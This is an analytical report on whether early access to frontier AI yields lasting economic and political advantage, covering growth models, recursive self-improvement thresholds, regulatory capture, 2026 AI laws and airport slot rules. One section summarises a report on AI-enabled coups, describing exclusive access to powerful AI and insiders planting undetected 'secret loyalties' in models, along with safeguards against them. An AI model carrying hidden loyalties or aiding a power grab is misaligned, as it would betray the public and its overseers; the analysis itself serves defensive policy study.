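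These percentages depend on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, but $\lambda_x$ can be as high as 0.5 in the explosion cases, so most of those leads keep reinforcing themselves. The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions only if it controlled something the leader needed. That is possible with advanced chips, but Sytsma assumes it.

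The simulations also count every diverging run as a decisive economic advantage, including the ones that strong denial would have stopped. But by Sytsma's definition, a lead isn't decisive if the follower can still undo it.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. A technology lead reinforces itself when $\lambda_x$ is positive, which is the case in 62.5% of the runs, and all of those runs diverge. Most runs therefore diverge largely because of the range Sytsma chose.

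The published totals allow a rough separation. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a negative $\lambda_x$. Some 840 runs converged, and all of them must be among those 1,500. So if technology leads don't reinforce themselves, the gap closes in a little over half of the runs, and only about 5% reach a hundredfold gap. With self-reinforcement, about 78% do. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but disagrees about self-reinforcement can reweight the result:

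| Chance that a technology lead reinforces itself | Chance of a 100-fold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |

The top of the range is also weakly supported. Sytsma started from an estimate by Eth and Davidson that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times faster. He used a factor of four, which is an increase of three times the current rate. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology quality and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would remain after imitation. Since the logarithm of software efficiency now grows by about 1.4 a year, this gives $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times 1.4$, or roughly 0.5.

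But that calculation produces a difference between two growth rates, whereas $\lambda_x$ multiplies the gap itself. The two are equal only when the log gap is 1. If the leader's technology grew faster by a constant 0.5 a year, a log gap of 0.25 would become a hundredfold technology lead in almost nine years. With $\lambda_x$ at 0.5, it takes less than six years, and after 20 years the ratio between the two blocs' technology has more than 2,300 digits. Sytsma acknowledges this exaggeration and notes that the gap would eventually stop growing, at some large but finite size, if followers caught up faster the further behind they were. The equations are more useful for showing whether a small lead will grow or shrink than for predicting how large it will get.

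The runs are also of limited use for deciding how long early access should last, because the share that converge doesn't depend on the length of the head start. The equations are linear except where hardware runs short, so doubling every gap at the end of the head start doubles every gap at each later date, but a closing gap still closes. The shares in the table range from 20.0% to 23.6%, which is about the variation chance would produce in batches of 500 runs.

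In reality, the length of a lead might matter a great deal. A company two months behind can usually keep its investors and best staff, while one two years behind may lose both. In that case, a short lead would fade but a long one would last. The opposite is also possible, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. The model's assumptions rule out both possibilities, so it can't be used to find a safe length for a period of early access.

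### Blocs, developers and customers

In Sytsma's model, each bloc has its own workers, savings and data centres. The model does not include companies or individuals, and it has no separate term for who may use a particular AI system. If the follower's firms buy the leader's AI a few months late, the model represents this only through how fast the gaps close. Applying the equations to early access therefore requires working out which of the loops a given holder of early access has.

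A developer has all of these loops. It learns from how people use its models, and better models bring in more users and more money for chips. A developer that reserves its best model for its own staff gives rivals less to copy, which makes $\lambda_x$ less negative, but it also learns less from customers and earns less. Its research staff would have to gain enough from sole use of the model to make up for both losses. So the development flywheel and the loop through income mostly reward wide release, and only self-reinforcing research gives a developer a strong reason to keep a model to itself.

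A customer such as a bank lacks the most important part of the flywheel, because it doesn't use what it learns from AI to build a next model of its own. Its lead could still grow if what it learned, such as how to reorganize a trading desk around AI, were hard for others to imitate. That loop would be much weaker than the one Sytsma describes, and probably closer to the ordinary advantage of an early adopter.

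### Does AI research already feed on itself?

The case for a growing lead thus depends mostly on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how much would be enough. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding staff and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In its simplest form, their condition multiplies three quantities:

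$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first quantity, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Algorithms are more efficient when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of the same ability. Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments and AI used in research. The paper takes both efficiency and effort to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.

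The last quantity, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capability improves when algorithms do. On Epoch AI's general index, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The middle quantity, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much each extra point adds to research effort, and it has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

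Almost no direct evidence exists on that middle quantity. The paper roughly estimates it from a survey in the system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic's technical staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain. The company's best model improved by 16 points between then and Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach 15% per point, research would have had to become almost twelve times as productive.

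Both sides of the comparison are shaky, as a few alternative assumptions show:

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|
| Needed, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year | 15% |
| Needed, if it grows tenfold every year | 7% |
| Estimated from a fourfold gain over 16 points | 9% |
| Estimated if the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 17% |
| Estimated from METR's survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times | 2–4% |

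The tenfold figure is a newer estimate by Anson Ho, also cited in the paper. It covers the whole process of building a model, while the threefold figure covers only the initial training. If Ho is right and research effort still triples each year, the 9% estimate is already over the threshold. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

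In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most reasonable reading is that AI research probably wasn't sustaining its own acceleration by September 2026, but the feedback was getting stronger and might not have been far below the threshold.

Some other evidence points to strong feedback. The paper reports that Anthropic compared the decisions its researchers and its models made during AI research. Mythos Preview's decisions were better than the researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

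However, lines of code are a poor measure of research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now have so much generated code that reviewing it has become the bottleneck. Any measure of AI's share of the work has the same weakness, because the remaining human work can still limit how fast research moves.

AI working alone was less impressive in a test by METR, which asked six models to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The volunteers had already made training many times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% now took them about 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that the models could spend up to $10,000 but made only small contributions. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, but a leading developer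 is in much the same position with its own training methods.

### From faster research to a wider lead

Even if AI research did sustain its own acceleration, the leader wouldn't necessarily pull away. Suppose two developers have the same staff and chips, the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient, and neither can copy the other. If 1% better algorithms help researchers who use the resulting AI produce 0.6% more new improvements, the leader finds more improvements than the follower, but its efficiency grows at only about three quarters of the follower's percentage rate, so its relative lead shrinks. If 1% better algorithms lead to 1.3% more improvements, the leader's efficiency grows 23% faster than the follower's and its relative lead widens.

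The threshold between these cases is the one that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Once the follower can copy the leader, the leader has to be well past that threshold, because its research advantage must outweigh everything the follower learns from it. So a positive $\lambda_x$ in Sytsma's model requires more than self-sustaining acceleration, unless the leader also has more staff or chips.

A whole field can also accelerate without any one developer pulling ahead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organizations that share improvements. In the model, they can together reach the point where progress amplifies itself, even if none could alone. A developer that stopped sharing might then slow everyone down, including itself. Whether it came out ahead would depend on how much it had been getting from the others.

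An acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than with others, particularly where testing an idea takes few resources. If the software that runs a model's calculations is already 50% efficient, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Progress would then surge and stall until AI could help with the remaining parts. Sytsma's model holds $\lambda_x$ constant for 20 years, so it leaves out such surges. If $\lambda_x$ were 0.3 for two years and then fell to −0.2, copying alone would take three years to undo the extra lead, and the leader could use that time to turn the lead into a more durable advantage.

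Faster AI research also might not make anyone richer. The same paper distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI might get much better at work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at running a hospital. A developer could then lead by a wide margin in AI research but by much less in income, and Sytsma's hundredfold gap is a gap in income. However, developers might use the narrow abilities to discover algorithms that learn more efficiently, and the broad abilities could then improve quickly too.

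Revenue creates another feedback loop, one that doesn't depend on AI doing research. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that improve the next models. This closely resembles Sytsma's loop through income and hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that it already happens within companies. But they add that outside investors, not customers, finance most of what AI developers spend. A follower with confident investors can therefore buy as many chips as a leader with higher revenue, which weakens the loop as long as investors will back more than one developer.

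### Measurements that could settle it

Outsiders can't yet tell how strong the research feedback is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that such evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

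Staff surveys are the most common substitute, and they aren't very reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks how much AI research could speed up before anyone fully automates it. A company that waits for full automation before worrying about its lead could therefore wait too long.

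A randomized trial inside a developer would be much better. The company could give a new model to half of its research teams, leave the rest with the old model for two months, and hold every team's computing power fixed. It could then compare how much each half reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If the new model scored five points higher on Epoch AI's index, the teams using it would have to be more than twice as productive to meet the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar experiments and ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

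That trial would measure how fast the gains grow but not how fast they spread. Measuring the spread among developers requires a record of several releases, including the date staff began using each model. If leads reinforce themselves, a developer unusually far ahead should tend to extend its lead over the following months, after allowing for any difference in chips. If imitation is stronger, that lead should tend to shrink. Public indexes can't show this properly because they start counting only at release.

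A lottery would be enough to test whether early access gives customers a lasting advantage. Anthropic's programme for defenders had far fewer places in 2026 than there were organizations that could use one, so the company could have chosen some of the qualified applicants at random and admitted the others two months later. Researchers would compare the two groups on the day when everyone had the same model, and again after six months and a year. Because chance decided who went first, any remaining advantage would come from early access rather than greater skill.

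## Can early holders shape the rules and block redistribution?

The last two premises of the case for permanence are that early holders gain political influence and that they use it to prevent or outlast redistribution. A lottery among applicants would not reveal this kind of advantage. If the companies that got access first persuaded a government to change the law, the new law would also apply to the companies admitted later, so a comparison of the two groups might show no difference.

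*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Their average ratings put the centralization of power among the five most severe risks, with a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These ratings are opinions and cover power from any source, so they don't show that early access is the danger.

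### How access could turn into influence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry with a lot at stake can supply both. In return, it may want subsidies, fixed prices or, most relevant here, control over who can enter the market. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

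His theory, now known as regulatory capture, predicts that established companies will favour rules that newcomers find hard to meet. A developer's support for a safety law is consistent with this theory, but also with a belief that the law is needed. Telling these motives apart means examining what the law requires and of whom.

Early access could help a company win such rules because it knows more than the regulator. A developer's staff use a new model for weeks before most officials see it, and they choose which results to publish. They could exaggerate a danger to justify a licence that only their company can get, or play it down to avoid licensing. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that a sponsor of Illinois's AI safety bill alluded to Mythos, a model Anthropic had called too powerful a cyberweapon to release. He was relying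 partly on a company's description of its own product, although Britain's AI Security Institute had also measured a large jump in the model's hacking ability.

This advantage shrinks at general release, when anyone can test the model, but it lasts for functions that stay closed. Independent experts may not be able to supply the missing information. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) notes that universities often use computing credits from a small group of large providers, which makes it harder for them to check those companies' claims.

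Money is the most obvious source of influence, but early access adds to a company's wealth slowly. Most of the companies that got Mythos Preview first were already rich. AI companies and their investors also fund opposing political causes. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Such spending would protect early holders best on issues where they agree, such as a tax on AI profits.

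A government may also come to depend on a developer. Marciniak thinks private control is most dangerous when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. If a security agency could protect its networks only with one company's model, officials who wanted to fine that company would have to consider the risk that it would withdraw the service.

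But the United States can also put pressure on developers, as the June export-control suspension showed. It also had a second supplier of a similar model within about a month. Dependence gives developers more leverage over countries that have no frontier developer of their own and can't close the developer's main market.

Eligibility tests could favour early users even if nobody intended it. An agency that restricts a dangerous model may reasonably ask applicants to show that they have handled such a model safely before. Only companies with earlier access can show this, and each round of approvals gives them more of the experience that the next round requires. Anthropic's verification programme gave existing partners a milder form of this advantage by moving them into one of its new tiers, though newcomers could still apply.

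### Why the excluded may not organise

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group with a shared interest often defeats a much larger one. Let $V$ be the value of a policy to a whole group, $F_i$ the share that goes to member $i$, and $C$ the cost of campaigning for it. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone if

$$F_i V > C.$$

Suppose a restrictive rule is worth $600 million to six approved developers and costs 300,000 excluded organizations the same total amount. Each developer gains $100 million, so it would happily pay for a $10 million campaign for the rule by itself. Each excluded organization loses $2,000. They could match the campaign if everyone paid $34, but each would do better to keep its money and let the others pay.

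Saeri and colleagues' panel described a similar imbalance. It judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, but gave developers, governments and standards bodies the most responsibility for dealing with them. The most vulnerable groups therefore have to rely on others to act.

Olson's argument is weaker when those excluded include a few large companies. A bank that loses millions because a competitor got a model first can hire its own lobbyists, and a rival developer can spend as much on lobbying as the leader. Existing trade associations can also take up a new issue with little extra effort. So small firms and ordinary citizens are much more likely to stay silent than companies that nearly qualified for early access.

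### Why early rules can persist

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses an urn to explain how influence can outlast its original cause. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red eventually settles at a level largely determined by the early draws. If the first ball drawn is red, red ends up in the majority 75% of the time. If the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises red's chance of a final majority to only 54%.

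Pierson thinks early political choices are often hard to reverse because laws are hard to opt out of or replace, people adapt to them, and those who hold authority can use it to get more. Politics is also so complicated that voters may not notice a mistake or agree on its cause. Suppose an agency hurriedly writes a list of approved AI users. The companies on it hire compliance staff, the agency trains its staff on their systems, and officials copy the list when they write the next rule. Five years later, opening the list to other companies would be much harder than at the start.

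Pierson expects change to continue, but within limits that earlier choices set. His argument therefore supports acting early on access rules better than it supports the claim that early holders can never lose.

Legislatures would have particular trouble acting early in a rapid takeoff. Illinois enacted its AI safety law in July 2026, but most of the law's duties start in January 2028. If AI progress were ten times faster, the eighteen months in between would bring as much progress as fifteen years at today's rate.

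### When a leader no longer needs other people

A company that uses any of these mechanisms still has to persuade somebody, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) considers a small group that might not have to. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace those who refused.

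The report describes three ways that AI could make a coup easier. A head of state or chief executive could insist that an institution's AI systems obey him or her personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that goes undetected while others use them in the armed forces or government. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion.

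A developer that automated its research and pulled far ahead of its rivals would have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Its leaders, or officials who control the project, could then direct the equivalent of a huge expert staff without recruiting anyone who might object or warn the public. They could use it to plan a takeover, find weaknesses in military networks and develop weapons that nobody else could counter. They might also build secret loyalties into AI systems that other institutions will later rely on, including the systems that train the next models.

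A group that used AI to carry out a coup could refuse any redistribution. But a successful coup requires much more than early access. The AI has to cooperate, the group has to avoid detection, and its lead has to last until it can overcome the existing armed forces. Leads in 2026 were short. A coup that depended on AI soldiers would also have to wait until a military had automated much of its work, which would probably happen well after the first fast gains in research.

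Secret loyalties are harder to dismiss, because general release doesn't remove them. Selling a compromised model to every government would put it in more places where it could do harm. Competition between developers also does little to stop an insider whose company doesn't know what he has done.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping anyone, including the company's own leaders, take power illegitimately, and to protect training from tampering by staff. They also want developers to share information about new capabilities and give several independent parties access to them. Outside auditors would check that developers follow these rules.

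The report recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from directing enough AI systems to stage a coup. It also says the systems should obey the law rather than an individual. Both legislatures and executives should have the expertise to oversee developers, and governments should avoid merging frontier development into one central project unless they have to.

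Early government access therefore protects against a coup only if it reaches people who can check one another. America's voluntary framework gives access to federal agencies, which answer to the president. This helps the agencies catch a dangerous plan inside a company, but does much less to stop a president who wants to misuse the same model. Giving access to congressional experts and an independent body as well would protect better, though it would add a few more places from which someone could steal or misuse the model. A handful of extra institutions would be enough for this purpose, without a public release.

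### What companies wanted in 2026, and what they got

Illinois is a fairly demanding test of capture theory because its law puts new duties on the leading developers. From 2028, the largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and pay for a third-party audit every year. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the bill would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgments without national standards.

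Anthropic also got some changes. Legislators clarified who could conduct an audit, what it should cover and how it should protect proprietary information. They were responding to concerns from the company, state Republicans, a safety group and the state's emergency agency. They also delayed the law by a year and stated that it gave private citizens no right to sue, although CBS News doesn't report who asked for either change. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with just enough revenue to face the full duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

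But the law does little to keep newcomers out. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it covers only developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The heaviest duties, including the audits, fall on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can grow for a long time before it has to pay for an audit. If OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted to use the law against small competitors, they would have done better to oppose the revenue threshold. Cheaper computing will bring more developers under the law, but by itself it won't push them over that threshold.

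California took a lighter approach in September. Senate Bill 813 creates a group of state-approved verifiers, while Assembly Bill 1405 requires AI auditors to register. The legislator who wrote the second bill said the industry couldn't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Yet neither law makes developers commission an audit. A developer that does commission one may be able to use it in its defence if someone later sues over harm from its model, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls that phrase unclear.

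OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would give California its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The resulting law requires nothing new of OpenAI and might help it in court. It also gives large developers a modest advantage, because they can afford an optional audit more easily than small developers can.

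Auditors face a stricter barrier to entry. From 2029, anyone selling an audit covered by the law must register and meet rules on independence. Licensed accountants automatically satisfy some of these requirements, so established accounting firms may benefit more than any AI company. These rules resemble the occupational licensing that Stigler criticized, although a rule against conflicts of interest also has an obvious public purpose.

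On the day Governor Newsom signed the California bills, OpenAI sought further regulation by asking Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules. Such rules might burden its smaller rivals, or spare it from following different rules in every state, but they would also bind OpenAI. Whatever influence developers had in California, it didn't stop Newsom from looking beyond the law they had supported. Nine days after the signing, he ordered officials to consider much stronger measures, including verifiers who work inside frontier laboratories and a "kill switch" that the government would verify.

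Congress passed no such law. Instead, on September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

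The accord is the clearest case of companies writing their own rules. The week before, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and discussed concerns about AI regulation with him. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles the industry could accept, and sent a draft to other executives. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, Semafor, 2026) first reported this account, and *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (NDTV, 2026) summarizes it. The process took about a week, while Illinois will need eighteen months just to bring its law into full effect. In a fast takeoff, people who can draft a voluntary agreement quickly may settle a question before a legislature starts debating it.

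The agreement gives the six companies that signed it a great deal of discretion. They can choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement prescribes no testing method. The signatories will also meet regularly to develop standards. This doesn't stop anyone from entering the market now. But the agreement allows that regulation may become necessary, and if a legislature later makes those standards compulsory, the six companies will have written rules that their competitors must follow.

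In October Trump also announced a task force that will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Consultation reduces the difficulty of being heard, the problem Olson describes, but it doesn't give any of these groups a vote.

The day after the signing, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. Nothing public suggests the companies wanted it. The inquiry shows that friendly relations with the White House don't protect a developer from every federal agency, but it could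 end without a penalty. It would burden new entrants only if the FTC's eventual demands applied to them.

Companies lobbied for years before Europe's current rules took effect. In 2022 OpenAI argued against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, according to documents TIME published in 2023. Late that year the French, German and Italian governments pressed for self-regulation, which the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha also favoured. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were trying to catch up with the leaders, so their influence didn't come from having the best AI first.

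They got only part of what they wanted. The EU's AI Act does not automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk, and it gives open-source models some exemptions, but it still imposes binding duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the Illinois one, and the Act has no revenue threshold. It is therefore more likely than the Illinois law to burden a new developer, but it can also impose far more serious penalties on an established one.

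| Rule or action | What companies sought | What they got | Burden on entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | OpenAI and Anthropic backed it; TechNet opposed the audits | Compulsory audits, with changes that met Anthropic's concerns | Low until revenue passes $500 million |
| California auditor laws | OpenAI backed them; a software association opposed them | Optional audits that may help in court | Low for developers, higher for auditors |
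| White House accord | Principles that the industry could accept | Voluntary promises and a role in setting standards | None now; possible if the standards become law |
| FTC inquiry | No public request for it | An open investigation | None yet |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Lighter duties or self-regulation | Some exemptions, but binding duties and large fines | Full duties above the computing threshold, whatever the revenue |

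The accord fits the capture theory best, while Illinois fits it poorly. Developers influenced the details of several rules but did not get one that reserved the market for themselves. Business groups sometimes lost outright. Newsom signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, despite opposition from California's main business lobby, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

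None of these cases tests whether early holders could block redistribution, because none would have taken money, computing power or access from them and given it to others. Companies may accept an audit that costs a few million dollars but fight much harder against a tax on most of their profits or a duty to share their best model. A serious proposal for such a tax or duty would be a better test, especially if all the leading developers opposed it.

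### New influence or old influence

Large technology companies had lobbyists, money and friends in government long before they had restricted models. Marciniak traces their power to their control of chips, cloud services, data and the products through which people use AI. Zuckerberg's part in the accord looks like this older kind of influence. Meta wasn't among the eleven partners that Anthropic named when it launched Mythos Preview. Among those partners, Google and Nvidia signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Early access evidently wasn't necessary to write the agreement, and the companies that had it didn't all take the same position.

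If early access itself gives a company influence, that influence should rise after the company gets access, and by more than that of similar companies still waiting. Anthropic admitted its first partners in two groups, in April and June, so researchers could compare the groups with each other and with qualified applicants who came later. Suppose early partners' meetings with senior officials rose from ten to sixteen a year, while those of similar companies without access rose from ten to fourteen. Early access could then explain at most two of the six extra meetings. Researchers should also count the legal changes each company won, since a meeting may achieve nothing. The comparison could still mislead if Anthropic chose companies that were already becoming more important to the government.

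The comparison is harder for developers, because there are few of them and the ones with the best models also tend to be large. Researchers could instead follow one developer through periods when it was ahead and when it wasn't. If its influence depends on knowing what an unreleased model can do, that influence should fall once outsiders can test the model, while influence that comes from size should stay about the same.

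How a company persuades officials is also informative. Amazon's reported part in the June suspension is the nearest known case of an early holder affecting policy through its knowledge of a model, but Anthropic says this knowledge concerned Fable 5, which any customer could have tested. A company using test results that no outsider could check to win a rule in its own favour would be stronger evidence. The evidence would be stronger still if the rule required applicants to have had earlier access and the company defended that requirement after others had shown they could use the model safely.

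## Which terms keep an access arrangement open to change?

Several terms can entrench an allocation of access. One is a test that only earlier users can pass. Another is automatic renewal, which lets current users keep their places until somebody removes them. A developer may also promise current users exclusivity, which keeps their competitors out. If access widens only after a new decision, everyone else has to wait whenever the people in charge are slow or divided. Early users benefit from these terms, so nobody has to enforce the terms against them. An early user that became much stronger would gladly keep complying, and it could sue a developer that broke a promise of exclusivity.

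All of these terms favour the early users when nobody acts. In a rapid takeoff, legislatures and agencies will often fail to act in time, so an arrangement's defaults matter a great deal. The following terms make an arrangement easier to change.

| Term | What it does | Who enforces it | Would it bind a much stronger holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry by default | Special access ends on a set date unless someone justifies an extension | The developer against customers; a regulator or court against the developer | A customer, yes, if the model runs on the developer's machines; a developer, only while the state can compel it |
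| Published release criteria | Access widens once a model passes tests that outsiders can check | An evaluator certifies the result and a regulator acts on it | Weakly, since a developer could refuse the test |
| Rotation of early users | Different qualified users go first each time | Whoever keeps the list | A customer, yes; a developer's own staff never rotate |
| Limits on competitive use | Early users may repair software but not, say, design rival products | The developer, by monitoring use; competitors, if the contract lets them sue | A customer, until the profit from cheating exceeds the penalty |
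| Simultaneous access for evaluators | Outside testers start when the developer's staff do | A regulator, or a contract the developer can't cancel alone | Only if somebody with power acts on what they find |

Access terms are easier to enforce on customers than on developers. A developer can switch off a hosted model for any customer, however rich, but no outsider can switch off the developer's own use in the same way. If a customer holds the weights, enforcing an expiry date would depend on inspectors or courts.

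Expiry also has a safety problem. If a restriction on hacking functions lapsed because an agency missed a deadline, attackers would benefit. A better rule would keep the restriction but end the early users' privilege. If a model had not passed its tests by the deadline, early users could use it only for supervised repairs, not for ordinary business. Because they have the most influence over the developer, this would give the people best placed to get the tests finished a reason to want that.

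Release criteria are useful only if they name the test, the passing score, who runs the test and when. For example, a developer could promise to open a model's hacking functions to every vetted security firm once software makers had shipped fixes for 90% of the serious flaws the model found in its first 30 days. Without the 30-day limit, a model that kept finding flaws would never qualify for wider release.

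Outside evaluators usually receive a nearly finished model for a few weeks. An embedded evaluator would work inside the laboratory and get to use the same models as soon as the staff do. That would allow evaluation during the weeks when a developer can use a model to build its successor, which rules about customers don't cover. California's governor has asked officials to consider verifiers of this kind. Embedded evaluators would need the right to report to an authority without the developer's permission. Their pay and access to the building should not depend on the developer's goodwill, because the developer could then remove them when their findings mattered most.

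The size of a penalty matters too. A fixed fine, as in Illinois, means less to a company as it grows. A fine set as a share of turnover, as in Europe, grows with the company, but the state still has to be strong enough to collect it.

### Airport slots and the 80% rule

An airport slot is permission to take off or land at a busy airport at a particular time. Britain's eight most congested airports allocate slots under a 1993 European regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. An airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time in one season gets the same series in the next equivalent season. It can keep the series "in perpetuity" this way, according to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Airports Slot Allocation (Alleviation of Usage Requirements) Regulations* (2026).

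The rule did newcomers little harm while airports still had spare slots, but traffic outgrew the runways. The Department for Transport's *Airport slot reform* (2023) reports that about 92% of slots at these airports went to airlines that already held them, and more than 99% did at Heathrow. The law offers half of the remaining slots to new entrants first (European Commission, 2011), but at Heathrow that half is less than 0.5% of all slots. At the busiest airports, large numbers of slots often become available only when an airline goes bankrupt.

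Airlines defend the rule because it lets them plan. An airline that might lose its slots next year would hesitate to buy aircraft and train crews for a new route. The 80% requirement is supposed to stop airlines from hoarding slots, but governments have relaxed it when airlines couldn't easily meet it. Britain suspended it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East, it let airlines hand back up to 10% of their slots each season without losing their rights to them. Only two of the 38 airlines that answered the government's consultation opposed this relief, but all nine airports that answered did. The Department for Transport acknowledged that the relief would make it harder for other airlines to build up long-term rights.

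Both exceptions had a good reason. Without them, airlines might have flown nearly empty planes just to keep their slots, and the department estimated that its pandemic measures could have prevented up to 300,000 such flights at Heathrow. But both exceptions also protected existing slot holders. A rule that made AI partners use their access or lose it would have the same weakness, since they could keep their places by running pointless tasks on scarce chips.

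The United States had even more trouble reopening its allocation. It capped flights at five busy airports in 1969 as a temporary measure. In a rule of December 1985, it gave most slots to the airlines already using them and let airlines buy and sell slots. Trading concentrated the slots further. *Airline Competition* (1990), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that eight major airlines increased their share of slots from 70% to 96% in the three years after the rule. The rules on use also favoured big holders. According to GAO's *Slot-Controlled Airports*, airlines could meet the 80% requirement across their whole pool of slots, so an airline with many slots could leave some unused.

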